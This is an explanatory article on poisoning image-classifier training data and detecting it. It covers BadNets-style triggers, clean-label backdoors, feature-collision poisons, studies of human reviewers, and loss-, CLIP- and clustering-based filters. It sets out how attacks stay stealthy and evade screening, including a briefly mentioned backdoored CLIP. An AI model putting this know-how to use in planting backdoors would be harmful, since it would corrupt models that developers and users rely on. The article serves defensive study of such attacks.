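# Detecting Poisoned Training Images: Human Inspection, Automated Filters and Feature-Space Stealth

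## How training images are poisoned and where the traces lie

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "aeroplane". Developers build one by training a neural network on many labelled pictures, which they often gather from sources they do not control, such as the open web or outside vendors. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means altering or mislabelling training images so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Poisoning is older than modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

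### How a classifier learns from labelled images

A neural network can be trained to classify images using photographs scraped from the web, each labelled "bird", "frog" or "aeroplane". Each photograph is represented as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by adjustable weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The final layer gives one probability per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

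The weights usually start out random and the predictions worthless. Training compares each prediction with the label by means of a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the collection many times. Written out, the search is for

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

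where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ the network with weights θ, L the loss and n the number of images. Nothing in this formula separates an honest label from a malicious one. Images that the network gets wrong also push harder on the weights than images it gets right, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out, which helps to explain why a small number of awkward images can matter so much.

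Just before the final layer, the network has reduced the photograph to a much shorter list of numbers, called its feature vector. In InceptionV3, a widely used network, this vector has 2,048 entries. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) call the space of these vectors "feature space" in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Two frog photographs tend to be close together in this space even if they share almost no pixels, so the final layer only has to separate the classes with flat boundaries.

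### Four poisons in one collection

The crudest way to poison a training set is to flip labels. For example, the attacker labels an unaltered photograph of a frog as "bird". Flipped labels scattered through the training set lower the network's overall accuracy, but NIST notes that serious damage may require flipping a large percentage of them. An attacker who only wants the network to misclassify one particular picture can use fewer flipped labels. They add that picture to the training set with the wrong label, and the network memorises it.

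In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a small pattern, the trigger, into a corner of some frog and aeroplane photographs and labels them all "bird". The pattern is the only reliable clue to that label in these photographs, so the network learns to associate it with "bird". The network still classifies ordinary photographs about as well as it would have without the attack, but it labels nearly anything with the pattern "bird".

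Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this scheme in *BadNets*, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They first tested it on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label, error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network misclassified at least 99.91% of marked digits as intended. They then moved to US traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

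Gu and colleagues concluded that testing on clean held-out images is not enough to reveal a backdoor, since none of those images carries the trigger. This is right for average accuracy, but their results by class show a possible sign of poisoning. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful user might have questioned.

Anyone who inspects the training images can spot a frog labelled "bird". A clean-label backdoor avoids this by adding the trigger pattern only to real birds, so every label is correct. Adding the trigger alone mostly fails. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Even when a quarter of a class's images carried the trigger, the attack worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise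 the birds without the trigger, so it relied little on the trigger. They therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by changing the pixels slightly or by using an image generator to blend each image towards another class. The attack then worked because the trigger was easier to learn than the rest of the image.

A targeted clean-label poison needs no trigger. The attacker picks one aeroplane photograph that the finished model will be shown, and leaves it untouched. They then alter a frog photograph so that its feature vector lands next to the aeroplane's, which is called a feature collision. The alteration is so slight that any annotator would still label the photograph "frog". Training on the altered frog can make the model classify the aeroplane as a frog. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, accuracy on other images hardly changed.

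### What the attacker controls and what they know

These attacks require different kinds of access. Someone who supplies images but doesn't label them has to use clean-label poisons. Shafahi and colleagues describe the simplest route, which is to post the pictures online and wait for a data-collection bot to scrape them. An annotator who can change only the labels can still carry out label flipping, and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) deals with backdoors planted through labels alone. A vendor who supplies both images and labels can use any of the four attacks.

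*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) similarly sorts attacks into label-only, feature-only and label-feature attacks. "Feature" here means the picture's content, not the vector inside the network.

An attacker who controls the training run can plant a backdoor without poisoning any images. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who outsources training to a cloud provider, where an attacker could add poisoned images, change the learning settings or write the weights by hand. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious code and direct changes to weights alongside poisoned data as ways to plant a backdoor. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that tampered weights may leave no clear signature in the training data. Screening images cannot rule out such an attack, so a defender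 who did not run the training also has to check where the code and the weights came from.

To use a backdoor, an attacker must put the trigger in the training set and later in an input to the trained model, whereas a targeted attacker only has to wait for the model to receive the chosen image.

NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the data, the architecture and the training settings, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and a range of gray-box cases lies between them. The white-box category also includes attackers who know which defence is in place and design their attacks to evade it.

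Turner and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker fully knows the architecture and training procedure. When they gave the attacker only a different dataset and a different type of network, the attack became weaker but could still succeed. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network and its weights but not the training data, which is plausible because many developers start from the same few public networks. The dirty-label attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) sees the public training set and uses a public network to pick images, but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training. Keeping the model secret is therefore poor protection against dirty-label backdoors. It should hinder feature collisions more, because the attacker computes those against a particular network.

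### Three places to look

One trace is a mismatch between image and label, which both flipped labels and dirty-label backdoors leave. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) points out that dirty-label poisons can still be detected through this mismatch even as their triggers become harder to see. *Checkerboard* (2026) likewise treats the mismatch as the main reason dirty-label attacks are less stealthy.

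Even a simple classifier can detect some dirty-label poisons. Turner and colleagues trained one on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to score a 50,000-image training set containing 100 such poisons. The 300 images whose labels fitted worst included about 20 of the 100 poisons, whereas a random draw of 300 would include fewer than one on average.

Unusual pixels are another trace. The corner pattern in early backdoors is easy to see on a natural photograph, but attackers can make it fainter. Turner and colleagues replaced the black-and-white pattern with a shift of 16 brightness levels out of 255, and the attack still worked with 300 poisoned images. A feature-collision attack spreads small changes over the whole image, so there may be no single spot for a reviewer to notice.

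The last trace is an unusual position in feature space. An altered image of a frog may still look like a frog, but if its feature vector lies among those of aeroplanes, its position doesn't match its label. Clean-label backdoors can leave the same trace. *HaS-Nets* (2020) describes the blended images of Turner and colleagues as looking harmless but being highly inconsistent in their internal representation.

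An image's position in feature space depends on the network that computes its vector. Shafahi and colleagues placed a single poisoned frog on top of its target aeroplane in the feature space of a clean network. When they retrained all the layers with the frog included, it moved back among the other frogs and the attack failed. Anyone running a feature-space check therefore has to choose which network to use, and whether to use one that has already been trained on the suspect images.

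| Attack | Image and label disagree | Unusual pixels | Odd position in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | Yes | No | Usually: a frog among frogs, but labelled "bird" |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Yes | Yes, though the trigger may be faint | Often |
| Clean-label backdoor | No | Trigger and slight alterations, both possibly faint | Often |
| Targeted clean-label poison | No | Slight, spread over the picture | Yes, in the network the attacker aimed at; it may vanish after retraining |
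| Tampered weights or code | No | No | No |

### Why an outlier is not the same as a poison

Most automatic checks look for images that stand out, but many clean images also stand out, such as a seaplane moored on a lake or a bird in black silhouette. Shafahi and colleagues found 50 unusual but clean aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 that their network classified correctly with low confidence. Their targeted attack succeeded on 70% of these images, compared with 53% of aeroplanes chosen at random. A filter that removes every odd-looking aeroplane would deprive the model of rare examples, and could well make it less reliable on the kind of image that is already easier to attack.

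Automatic checks can miss poisoned images. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on their clean-label poisons during training and found it similar to the loss on clean images, and often much lower, because the trigger made the poisons easy to classify. The loss stayed high only when they removed the trigger. A search for high-loss images would therefore have missed these poisons.

Zeng and colleagues used several outlier scores to select the cleanest images in a class where 10% were poisoned. One score measured each image's distance to a "typical" image reconstructed from the trained model. Against one clean-label backdoor, every image selected with this score was poisoned, whereas a random selection would have been 90% clean on average. Perhaps the model had learned the trigger as a typical feature of the class.

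Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that without some assumption about how the data are structured, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. Suppose one prolific bird photographer stamps a logo on every picture. The network may learn that the logo means "bird", just as it would learn a trigger, even though no one has attacked it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also gives examples of patches that act as backdoors in networks trained on clean data. Every detection method therefore depends on the accuracy of some assumption, for instance that poisons form a separate group in feature space, or that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

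### Counting the errors

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are poisoned, a poison rate of 10%. A check flags 150 photographs, 80 of them poisoned and 70 clean.

- The false negative rate is the share of poisons that the check passes as clean: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags: 70 of 900, or about 8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned: 80 of 150, or 53%.

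Precision depends heavily on how rare the poisons are. With the same two error rates, but 100 poisons among 100,000 photographs, the check would flag 80 poisons and about 7,770 clean images, so precision would drop to about 1%. A reported poison rate should also state what it is a percentage of, because some authors use the whole training set and others use one class. In CIFAR-10, 6% of a class is 0.6% of the set.

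Some authors, including Zeng and colleagues, define precision the other way round, as the share of clean images among those the check keeps. In the example, that is 830 of 850, or 97.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that a precision of about 97% could already weaken defences that use the kept images as a trusted reference.

The attack success rate measures how often the attack works on the trained model, not how well a check finds poisons. For a backdoor whose target is "bird", the defender adds the trigger to test photographs of frogs and aeroplanes and counts how many the model classifies as birds. If it classifies 150 out of 200 as birds, the rate is 75%. Turner and colleagues also leave real birds out of the count, but the formula in Abbasi and colleagues does not exclude them. Under that formula, a good model with no backdoor would still score about a third on a test set divided evenly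 among birds, frogs and aeroplanes, by classifying the birds correctly. A targeted poison has only one intended victim, so a single training run either succeeds or fails, and researchers have to repeat the whole attack with many targets to get a rate. The attack success rate can stay high even when a check has a low false negative rate, because 20 missed poisons may be enough for the attack to work.

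## Reviewing images by eye

The most obvious way to check a training set is to have a reviewer look at each photograph with its label and decide whether anything is wrong. People are good at noticing a wrong label, such as a frog labeled as a bird, but much worse at noticing a faint pattern on a correctly labeled photograph. How much worse depends on the attack, the images and the design of the review.

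### What professional labellers caught

Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each attack, and poisoned 100 images in every set. Three people inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one, so that practice on one attack could not affect their judgement of another. A web page showed each image with its label, and the reviewer had to decide whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

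One attack flipped labels at random. Ten were dirty-label backdoors, with triggers ranging from corner patches and watermarks to faint noise and slight warping. The other five were clean-label backdoors.

The reviewers caught 91.67% of the flipped labels. They missed 10.8% of the dirty-label backdoor images on average, and over 86% of the clean-label ones. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. For a set of 1,000 images, those rates work out roughly as follows:

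| Attack | Poisons caught, of 100 | Clean images flagged, of 900 | Poison rate before review | Poison rate after removing flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 92 | 82 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Dirty-label backdoors | 89 | 82 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label backdoors | at most 14 | 82 | 10% | about 9.5% |

The bottom row is close to what guessing would achieve. A reviewer who flagged 9.13% of the images at random would catch about 9 of the 100 poisons. The real reviewers caught at most 14, so looking at the images gained them at most about five poisons per set, and they also wrongly flagged 82 clean images. The 9.13% is an average over the whole study, so the gap for clean-label attacks could be a little wider or narrower. A hit rate, the share of poisons that reviewers catch, is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, because a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate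 of 100%.

The reviewers did no better on dirty-label backdoors than on flipped labels, even though the backdoor images carried a trigger as well as a wrong label. If they had been spotting many of the triggers, they should have missed fewer of the backdoor images, so they probably relied almost entirely on the label. The question may have encouraged this, since it mentioned the label explicitly and covered everything else only with the word "clean".

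Even when reviewers catch most poisoned images, the ones they miss may be enough for a backdoor to work. Zeng and colleagues point out that some backdoors in the literature need a poison rate of only 0.01%. If an attacker poisons 1% of a 50,000-image collection with a dirty-label backdoor and reviewers miss 10.8% of the poisoned images, 54 remain, which is about 0.1% of the collection.

The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny (32 by 32 pixels), and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to future work. Each attack had only three reviewers, so comparisons between individual attacks mean little. Three of the five clean-label attacks were versions of Narcissus, a backdoor that Zeng and several of the same colleagues had designed. They were also proposing an automatic filter as an alternative to human review. The 86% is an average over a few attacks that the researchers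 picked, and other clean-label attacks may be easier to see, though none of this makes the figure wrong.

### Tests by the designers of attacks

Researchers who design a new trigger sometimes ask people to look for it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) ran a test that later authors copied. Their trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. They mixed 25 photographs of German traffic signs with a warped copy of each, taught 40 people how the attack works, and asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They repeated the test with four older triggers.

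The viewers took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine, compared with 8.7% or less for each of the older triggers, so warping is much harder to see. They still caught 61.4% of the warped images and wrongly flagged only 17.4% of the clean ones, a gap of 44 percentage points, where guessing would give zero. These figures don't support Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that people cannot detect their backdoor images. Some viewers had evidently learned what to look for, because the two images they caught most often had a circular sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

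*BppAttack* (2022) repeated the procedure with another 40 trained viewers and a trigger that reduces the number of colour shades in an image. These viewers were wrong about half the time on both poisoned and clean images, which is what guessing would produce.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* used a different task, a forced choice. Twenty people, briefed on what triggers typically look like, saw groups of five images and had to pick the poisoned one in each. They saw 200 groups for each of three datasets and chose wrongly in 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45% of cases, close to the 80% expected from guessing. Because every viewer had to pick exactly one image per group, their general willingness to flag images didn't affect the score. However, the poisoned images came from an image generator, and according to the paper, the flaws in generated images make triggers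 harder to identify, so the result may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

*Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) also had 20 people choose among five images, with five groups per survey, and concluded that people can hardly see its trigger. In *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw a clean image and its poisoned version together and had to say which was malicious. For about half of the poisoned images, fewer than 48% of the answers were right. Guessing would give 50%, so the poisoning was effectively invisible in the typical image. Some images in the other half may still have been easy to spot. Those matter most to a defender, because a single obvious poison can prompt a closer look at its source.

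*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) tested 25 people on recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking ordinary pictures. One image in four was poisoned. One type of trigger was not tied to a particular place or colour, and at its faintest setting only one participant (4%) found it. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers, so the participants were not simply guessing. Perhaps one of the clean images looked odder than the poisoned one. They also failed to find a trigger when it was in the busiest part of the image.

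### What these authors had an interest in showing

All of these papers present an attack, and an attack looks better if people fail to notice it. The researchers chose the viewers, the task and the comparison, though this doesn't mean they cheated. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), for example, uses a visible object, such as a harness, as its trigger. The researchers asked 40 people to separate ten images with an added harness from ten that had contained one all along. For the rival attacks, they used ordinary clean images as the comparison. Their test measures whether the added harness looks real, which is reasonable, but not whether a reviewer would wonder why so many images in one class contain a harness.

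Careless viewers can also make a trigger look invisible. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to recruit workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid $0.50 per questionnaire and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. As a check, they included pairs of identical images and pairs of completely different ones. Over 200 questionnaires, the workers called about half the pairs of each kind different. If the researchers had shown these workers a new trigger without the check pairs, they could have reported it as undetectable.

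Nguyen and Tran's test has a safeguard against this, since their viewers caught over 90% of the images with older triggers and so must have been paying attention. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports results only for its own trigger, so its scores of almost exactly 80% could come from an invisible trigger, inattentive viewers or both.

Some papers claim that an attack is hard for people to notice but don't test this with human viewers. In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) put a trigger on images but change only some of their labels. They say this makes it harder for a human inspector to connect the trigger with the target class, but they tested the attack only against two automatic defences. Their argument suggests that reviewers should flag an odd patch even when the label is right.

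### An outside test of 20 attacks

Liu and colleagues re-created 20 published attacks rather than promoting one of their own. Ten were backdoors and ten were evasion attacks, which alter the images given to a finished model. Computer science students at three institutions judged the altered images in questionnaires of 20 items each. The 1,526 responses contained 30,369 judgements.

One group of students saw each altered image beside its original. A second group saw three clean images from the same dataset as a reference, but not the original. The last group had nothing to compare the images with.

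| Share of images flagged | Beside the original | With three clean reference images | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images (false positives) | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Square patch trigger | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| WaNet's warp | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks are not stealthy, which is a fair reading of the averages. They also report that students without references caught more altered images than students with them, and take this as evidence against the common claim that novices are easy to fool. But the students without references were more suspicious in general, and also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. They were no better at telling the two kinds apart, since the gap between the rates at which students flagged altered and clean images was about 50 percentage points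 with references and 44 without.

In the same comparison, students who didn't have the original image flagged WaNet's warped images only 5 to 9 percentage points more often than clean ones. Viewers in Nguyen and Tran's study did much better, perhaps because they had learned how the attack works and because each set contained both the clean and warped versions of every sign.

The students' accuracy depended heavily on image content. They had more trouble finding both small patches and faint noise in the big, detailed photographs of ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures. On artificial digits with plain backgrounds, they found most attacks suspicious. With no references, they flagged 48.8% of the clean images in MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on colourful backgrounds, but never more than 5.5% of those in ImageNet. A false positive rate measured on one collection therefore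 does not reliably predict the rate on another.

These results differ from those of Zeng and colleagues, but the tasks were also quite different. Students noticed backdoors based on faint noise over the whole image about 70% to 80% of the time, whereas professional labellers missed most of the clean-label backdoors. The students looked at 20 images, many of them altered, and judged only their appearance. The labellers looked at 1,000 images, one in ten of them poisoned, and had to check labels as well. Screening a real collection is much more like the labellers' task, and usually harder, since poisons may be far rarer than one in ten. The students' results are better read as showing what people can see when they are looking for alterations.

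### Why a small pixel distance does not mean invisible

Attack papers often describe an alteration as imperceptible because it changes each pixel only slightly. To make this precise, write δ for the list of changes, with one entry δᵢ for each colour value in the image. There are several common ways to measure its size:

- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| is the largest change to any single value.
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) measures the overall change and gives extra weight to large ones.
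- ‖δ‖₀ is the number of values that changed at all.

A bound such as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16 means that no colour value has moved by more than 16 of its 255 levels, or about 6%. It does not restrict how the changes are arranged. If an attacker brightens every pixel of a bird photograph by 16 levels, the result is a slightly brighter photograph that nobody without the original would object to. If the attacker instead raises and lowers alternate blocks of pixels by 16 levels, ‖δ‖∞, ‖δ‖₂ and ‖δ‖₀ are all the same as before, but the change could show up as a chequered texture on a clear sky.

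*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used a bound of 16 and stated that human inspection won't reveal the attack, because the trigger itself never appears in the training images. The poisoned images still contain noise, however, and Liu and colleagues included them in their test among the noise-based backdoors, which students noticed 70% to 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also checked how well 24 numerical measures predict what people notice. They ranked the attacks by each measure and by how often students flagged them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For ‖δ‖∞, the correlation was 0.68 when students saw the original, 0.54 when they had reference images and 0.38 when they had neither. Among noise-based attacks alone, with reference images, it was only 0.05, compared with 0.78 for the sum of all the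 changes. The 0.05 is low partly because many of these attacks used the same bound and so barely differed on ‖δ‖∞. It does mean, though, that two attacks with the same bound can differ a lot in visibility.

Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. WaNet warps images, which moves sharp edges and changes some pixels a great deal. Its largest pixel change was about four times that of a standard noise attack, yet students noticed the warp much less often than they noticed noise attacks in general.

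More elaborate measures are designed to approximate human vision. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and LPIPS compares their activations in a trained neural network. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) uses both to argue that its trigger is unnoticeable. Of the 24 measures, LPIPS best predicted what students noticed when they couldn't see the original, but the correlation was only 0.64 when they had reference images and 0.59 when they had none.

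All these distances compare an image with its original, which a reviewer usually doesn't have. One attack in the test by Liu and colleagues applied an Instagram colour filter, which changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot. Students noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the image beside its original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without the original, because a filtered photograph looks like a normal one. So neither a small distance nor a large one establishes whether a reviewer will notice an alteration.

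### Setting up a review session

The label should appear next to the image, since most of what reviewers catch is wrong labels. It is better to ask "Does the label fit the picture?" and "Does anything in the picture look added or altered?" separately. Zeng and colleagues combined these questions, which makes it hard to tell why a reviewer flagged an image. Separate answers also help distinguish a wrong label, which may be an honest mistake, from the same odd patch in ten bird images, which needs an explanation.

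It is worth showing the reviewer a few reference images that the defender trusts. In the test by Liu and colleagues, reference images cut the false positive rate from 23.7% to 12.5% overall, and from 48.8% to 30.3% on MNIST-M. References from the same class as the image under review seem sensible, because they show the reviewer how much ordinary images of that class vary.

Reviewers need to enlarge small images. Liu and colleagues displayed 32-pixel images at four times their original size and shrank ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels. Shrinking is risky in a real review because it can blur away a small trigger, so reviewers should also be able to see large photographs at full size.

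More reviewers per image help with some poisons and not with others. The table takes the error rates from Zeng and colleagues and assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently:

| Flag an image if... | Dirty-label poisons missed | Clean-label poisons missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer flags it | 10.8% | 86% | 9.1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 3.2% | 95% | 2.3% |
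| Any of three flags it | 0.1% | 64% | 25% |

A majority vote of three reviewers reduces both misses and false alarms for dirty-label poisons, but it misses more clean-label poisons than a single reviewer does, because two people rarely flag the same one. Flagging an image whenever any of the three objects still misses 64% of clean-label poisons and wrongly flags a quarter of the clean images. In practice, extra reviewers will help less than these figures suggest, since people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images. Reviewers should at least work without seeing each other's answers.

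The defender also needs to know how well these reviewers detect poisons in this collection, and can measure this by seeding the session with known poisons. The defender copies some trusted images, flips the labels of some copies and adds patches or faint patterns to others, then mixes them into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. The share of unaltered trusted images that reviewers flag gives the false positive rate. The defender should report the hit rate separately for each kind of seed, because an average would hide the most important difference, which is between the hit rates for flipped labels and faint patterns. Before training, the defender must remove all the altered copies.

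The number of seeds limits what the defender can conclude. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeds, the best estimate of their hit rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. If they catch 100 of 100, they could still be missing up to about 3% of such poisons. Good results on one kind of trigger are also weak evidence about another, because a reviewer who spots every corner patch may see nothing wrong with a warped image.

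Seeding works just as well for testing a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures, as a reviewer. Anyone who proposes using one should report its hit rate and false positive rate on the same seeds.

The students who had reference images took a median of 66 seconds to review 20 images, or about 3.3 seconds each. At that pace, one reviewer would need 55 minutes for 1,000 images. Few teams can review a large collection in full, so it helps to rank the images automatically first and show reviewers the most suspicious ones.

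### Visual aids

Seeing the original image helped students more than anything else in these tests. It raised the share of altered images they flagged from 62.2% to 75.9% and cut false positives by more than half. But a defender who has the original hardly needs human reviewers, because a program can subtract one image from the other and report every pixel that differs. This is worth doing whenever a vendor supplies a copy of a public dataset, although resizing or recompressing the files also changes pixels, so a difference does not prove poisoning.

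Magnification should help reviewers spot small patches and single odd pixels, but there is little evidence on how much. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images for everybody, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from enlargement. Magnification also makes ordinary blur and jagged edges more obvious, which may lead to more false positives.

Contrast amplification exaggerates the differences between neighbouring pixels. A fourfold increase turns a 16-level pattern on a clear sky into a 64-level one, which is much easier to see. In a photograph of leaves or gravel, the same setting also amplifies the natural texture, so the pattern stays hidden. Attack papers often print residual maps that show their triggers clearly, but these maps magnify the difference between the poisoned image and its original, which a reviewer with only the poisoned image cannot compute. Contrast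 amplification does not help reveal a warp like WaNet's, which adds no pattern to amplify.

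## Checking labels and pixels against a trusted clean set

The simplest way to rank images for review needs a trusted set, a small set of images that the defender believes to be free of poison. These might come from a reliable source or from very careful inspection. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the trusted set alone, runs it on every image in the suspect collection, and computes the loss for the label that came with each image:

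s(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for image x. A bird photograph labelled "bird" might get a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1, while a frog photograph labelled "bird" might get 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. Reviewers start with the highest-loss images and work down.

### Ranking images by loss

In the test by Turner and colleagues described earlier, the 300 images with the highest loss contained about 20 of the 100 poisons. On average, 300 images picked at random from the full 50,000 would contain 0.6, so a reviewer would find about 33 times as many poisons by inspecting the highest-loss images. At 3.3 seconds per image, checking all 300 would take under 17 minutes.

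The other 80 poisons still make up 0.16% of the collection, which is more than enough for some backdoors, so deleting the 20 and training on the rest would be a mistake. The ranking is better for detecting that a collection has been poisoned than for removing the poisons. Twenty images of frogs and lorries labelled "bird", all with the same pattern in the corner, are a good reason to distrust the supplier. Once reviewers have seen a fixed pattern, a program can also search the whole collection for it.

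About 280 of the 300 images were clean. With 1,024 trusted images, the classifier had only about 100 examples per class, so it probably gave high losses to many clean images that it couldn't recognise. A better classifier should rank more of the poisons at the top. Turner and colleagues call their check rudimentary. They ran it to show why attackers would want correct labels, so they had little reason to improve it.

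A plausible label removes most of this signal. If the attacker adds a trigger to an image of a real bird and leaves the label alone, a classifier trained on trusted images still recognises the bird, because it has never learned the trigger. Turner and colleagues also altered their clean-label poisons to make them hard to classify. Such alterations often confuse other networks too, so the loss may be a little higher than usual. But even if such an image ranks near the top, a reviewer will see a bird labelled "bird" and probably pass it.

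### Using CLIP to judge the labels

A defender without a trusted set can check the labels with a model that someone else trained on other data. One such model is CLIP, which is public and was trained on pairs of images and captions. Without further training, it can estimate how well each class name fits an image. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes the same loss as above, but with CLIP's probabilities. A high loss suggests a wrong label.

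They add another score for poisons with correct labels. They train a classifier on the suspect collection and record each image's loss after five passes through the data. A trigger is easy to learn, so images that carry one tend to have an unusually low loss at that stage. The defender ranks all images by each score and flags an image if either of these holds:

- its CLIP loss is in the highest 10%;
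- its loss under the suspect classifier is in the lowest 10%.

Images that are outside the extreme 20% on both scores count as clean, and the rest stay undecided.

Because the thresholds are percentages, this rule flags between 10% and 20% of any collection, even one with no poison. In the main test on CIFAR-10, 5% of the images were poisoned, so at most half of the flagged images could have been poisoned. These false positives matter less than they would if flagged images were deleted, because Xu and colleagues instead use the images to retrain the suspect classifier, lowering its confidence in the suspicious labels and moving its predictions towards CLIP's.

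After this retraining, the average success rate of 11 attacks fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Two of the attacks plant the backdoor by changing only labels, so no pixel check could find them, but their success rates still fell from over 99% to 0.5% or less. These figures are for the retrained model, and the retraining may have made up for poisons that the split missed. In one test, the attacker knew about the defence and used a half-transparent trigger with random parts missing. Many of the poisoned images fell outside the flagged region, but the attack success rate still dropped to 2.4%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how little of the trigger those images carried. A defender who only deleted the flagged images would have left these poisoned images in the collection.

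The label check depends on how well CLIP recognises the classes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time, and one dirty-label attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. Xu and colleagues also added noise to CLIP's predictions on Tiny ImageNet until its accuracy was 7.5%, and the defence still worked. Although 7.5% is the lower accuracy, it is 15 times better than guessing among Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, whereas 13.4% is barely better than guessing among SVHN's ten. Before using CLIP on a specialised collection, such as medical scans or factory parts, a defender should measure its accuracy on some images with known labels and compare it with chance.

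CLIP might itself contain a backdoor, since its training data also came from the web. Xu and colleagues tested a version of CLIP backdoored with the same trigger and target class as the poisoned collection, which should have made the wrong labels look right to CLIP. The defence still worked, because the poisoned images could be identified by the suspect classifier's low loss on them. They tried this only with a simple corner patch, so the result is weak evidence about subtler triggers.

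### Clustering with a little human help

Another way to judge labels is to group the images without using the labels at all. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, call their version LABOR. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect collection in the ordinary way. If there is a backdoor, the classifier learns to call a marked frog a "bird".
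2. Sort the same images into as many clusters as there are classes, using a method that ignores labels. A marked frog should end up among the other frogs, because the trigger covers little of the picture.
3. Have a person look at 5 to 20 images from each cluster and name the cluster after the majority.
4. Remove every image for which the classifier's prediction differs from the name of its cluster.

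The third step needs few images because a majority vote is forgiving. If a share p of a cluster's images belong to its main class and the person checks n of them, the chance of a correct name is

P = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

With p = 80% and n = 15, this is 99.6%. Naming all ten clusters in CIFAR-10 would then require looking at 150 of the 50,000 images.

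Luo and colleagues tested LABOR on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger and 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set. LABOR removed 5,253 images, at least 4,753 of them clean, which is nearly one in ten of all the clean images. The attack success rate fell from 99.67% to 11.70%, and accuracy on clean images only from 93.01% to 92.70%. However, many of the clean images removed were probably unusual examples of their class, and average accuracy is a poor measure of what the model loses without them.

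LABOR's drawbacks were greater on a harder dataset. On 100,000 ImageNet photographs in 200 classes, 10% of them poisoned, it removed 28,579 images, including at least a fifth of the clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 93.27% to 12.35%. Luo and colleagues describe a rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 as close to random guessing, but guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%, so part of the backdoor probably survived in the ImageNet test.

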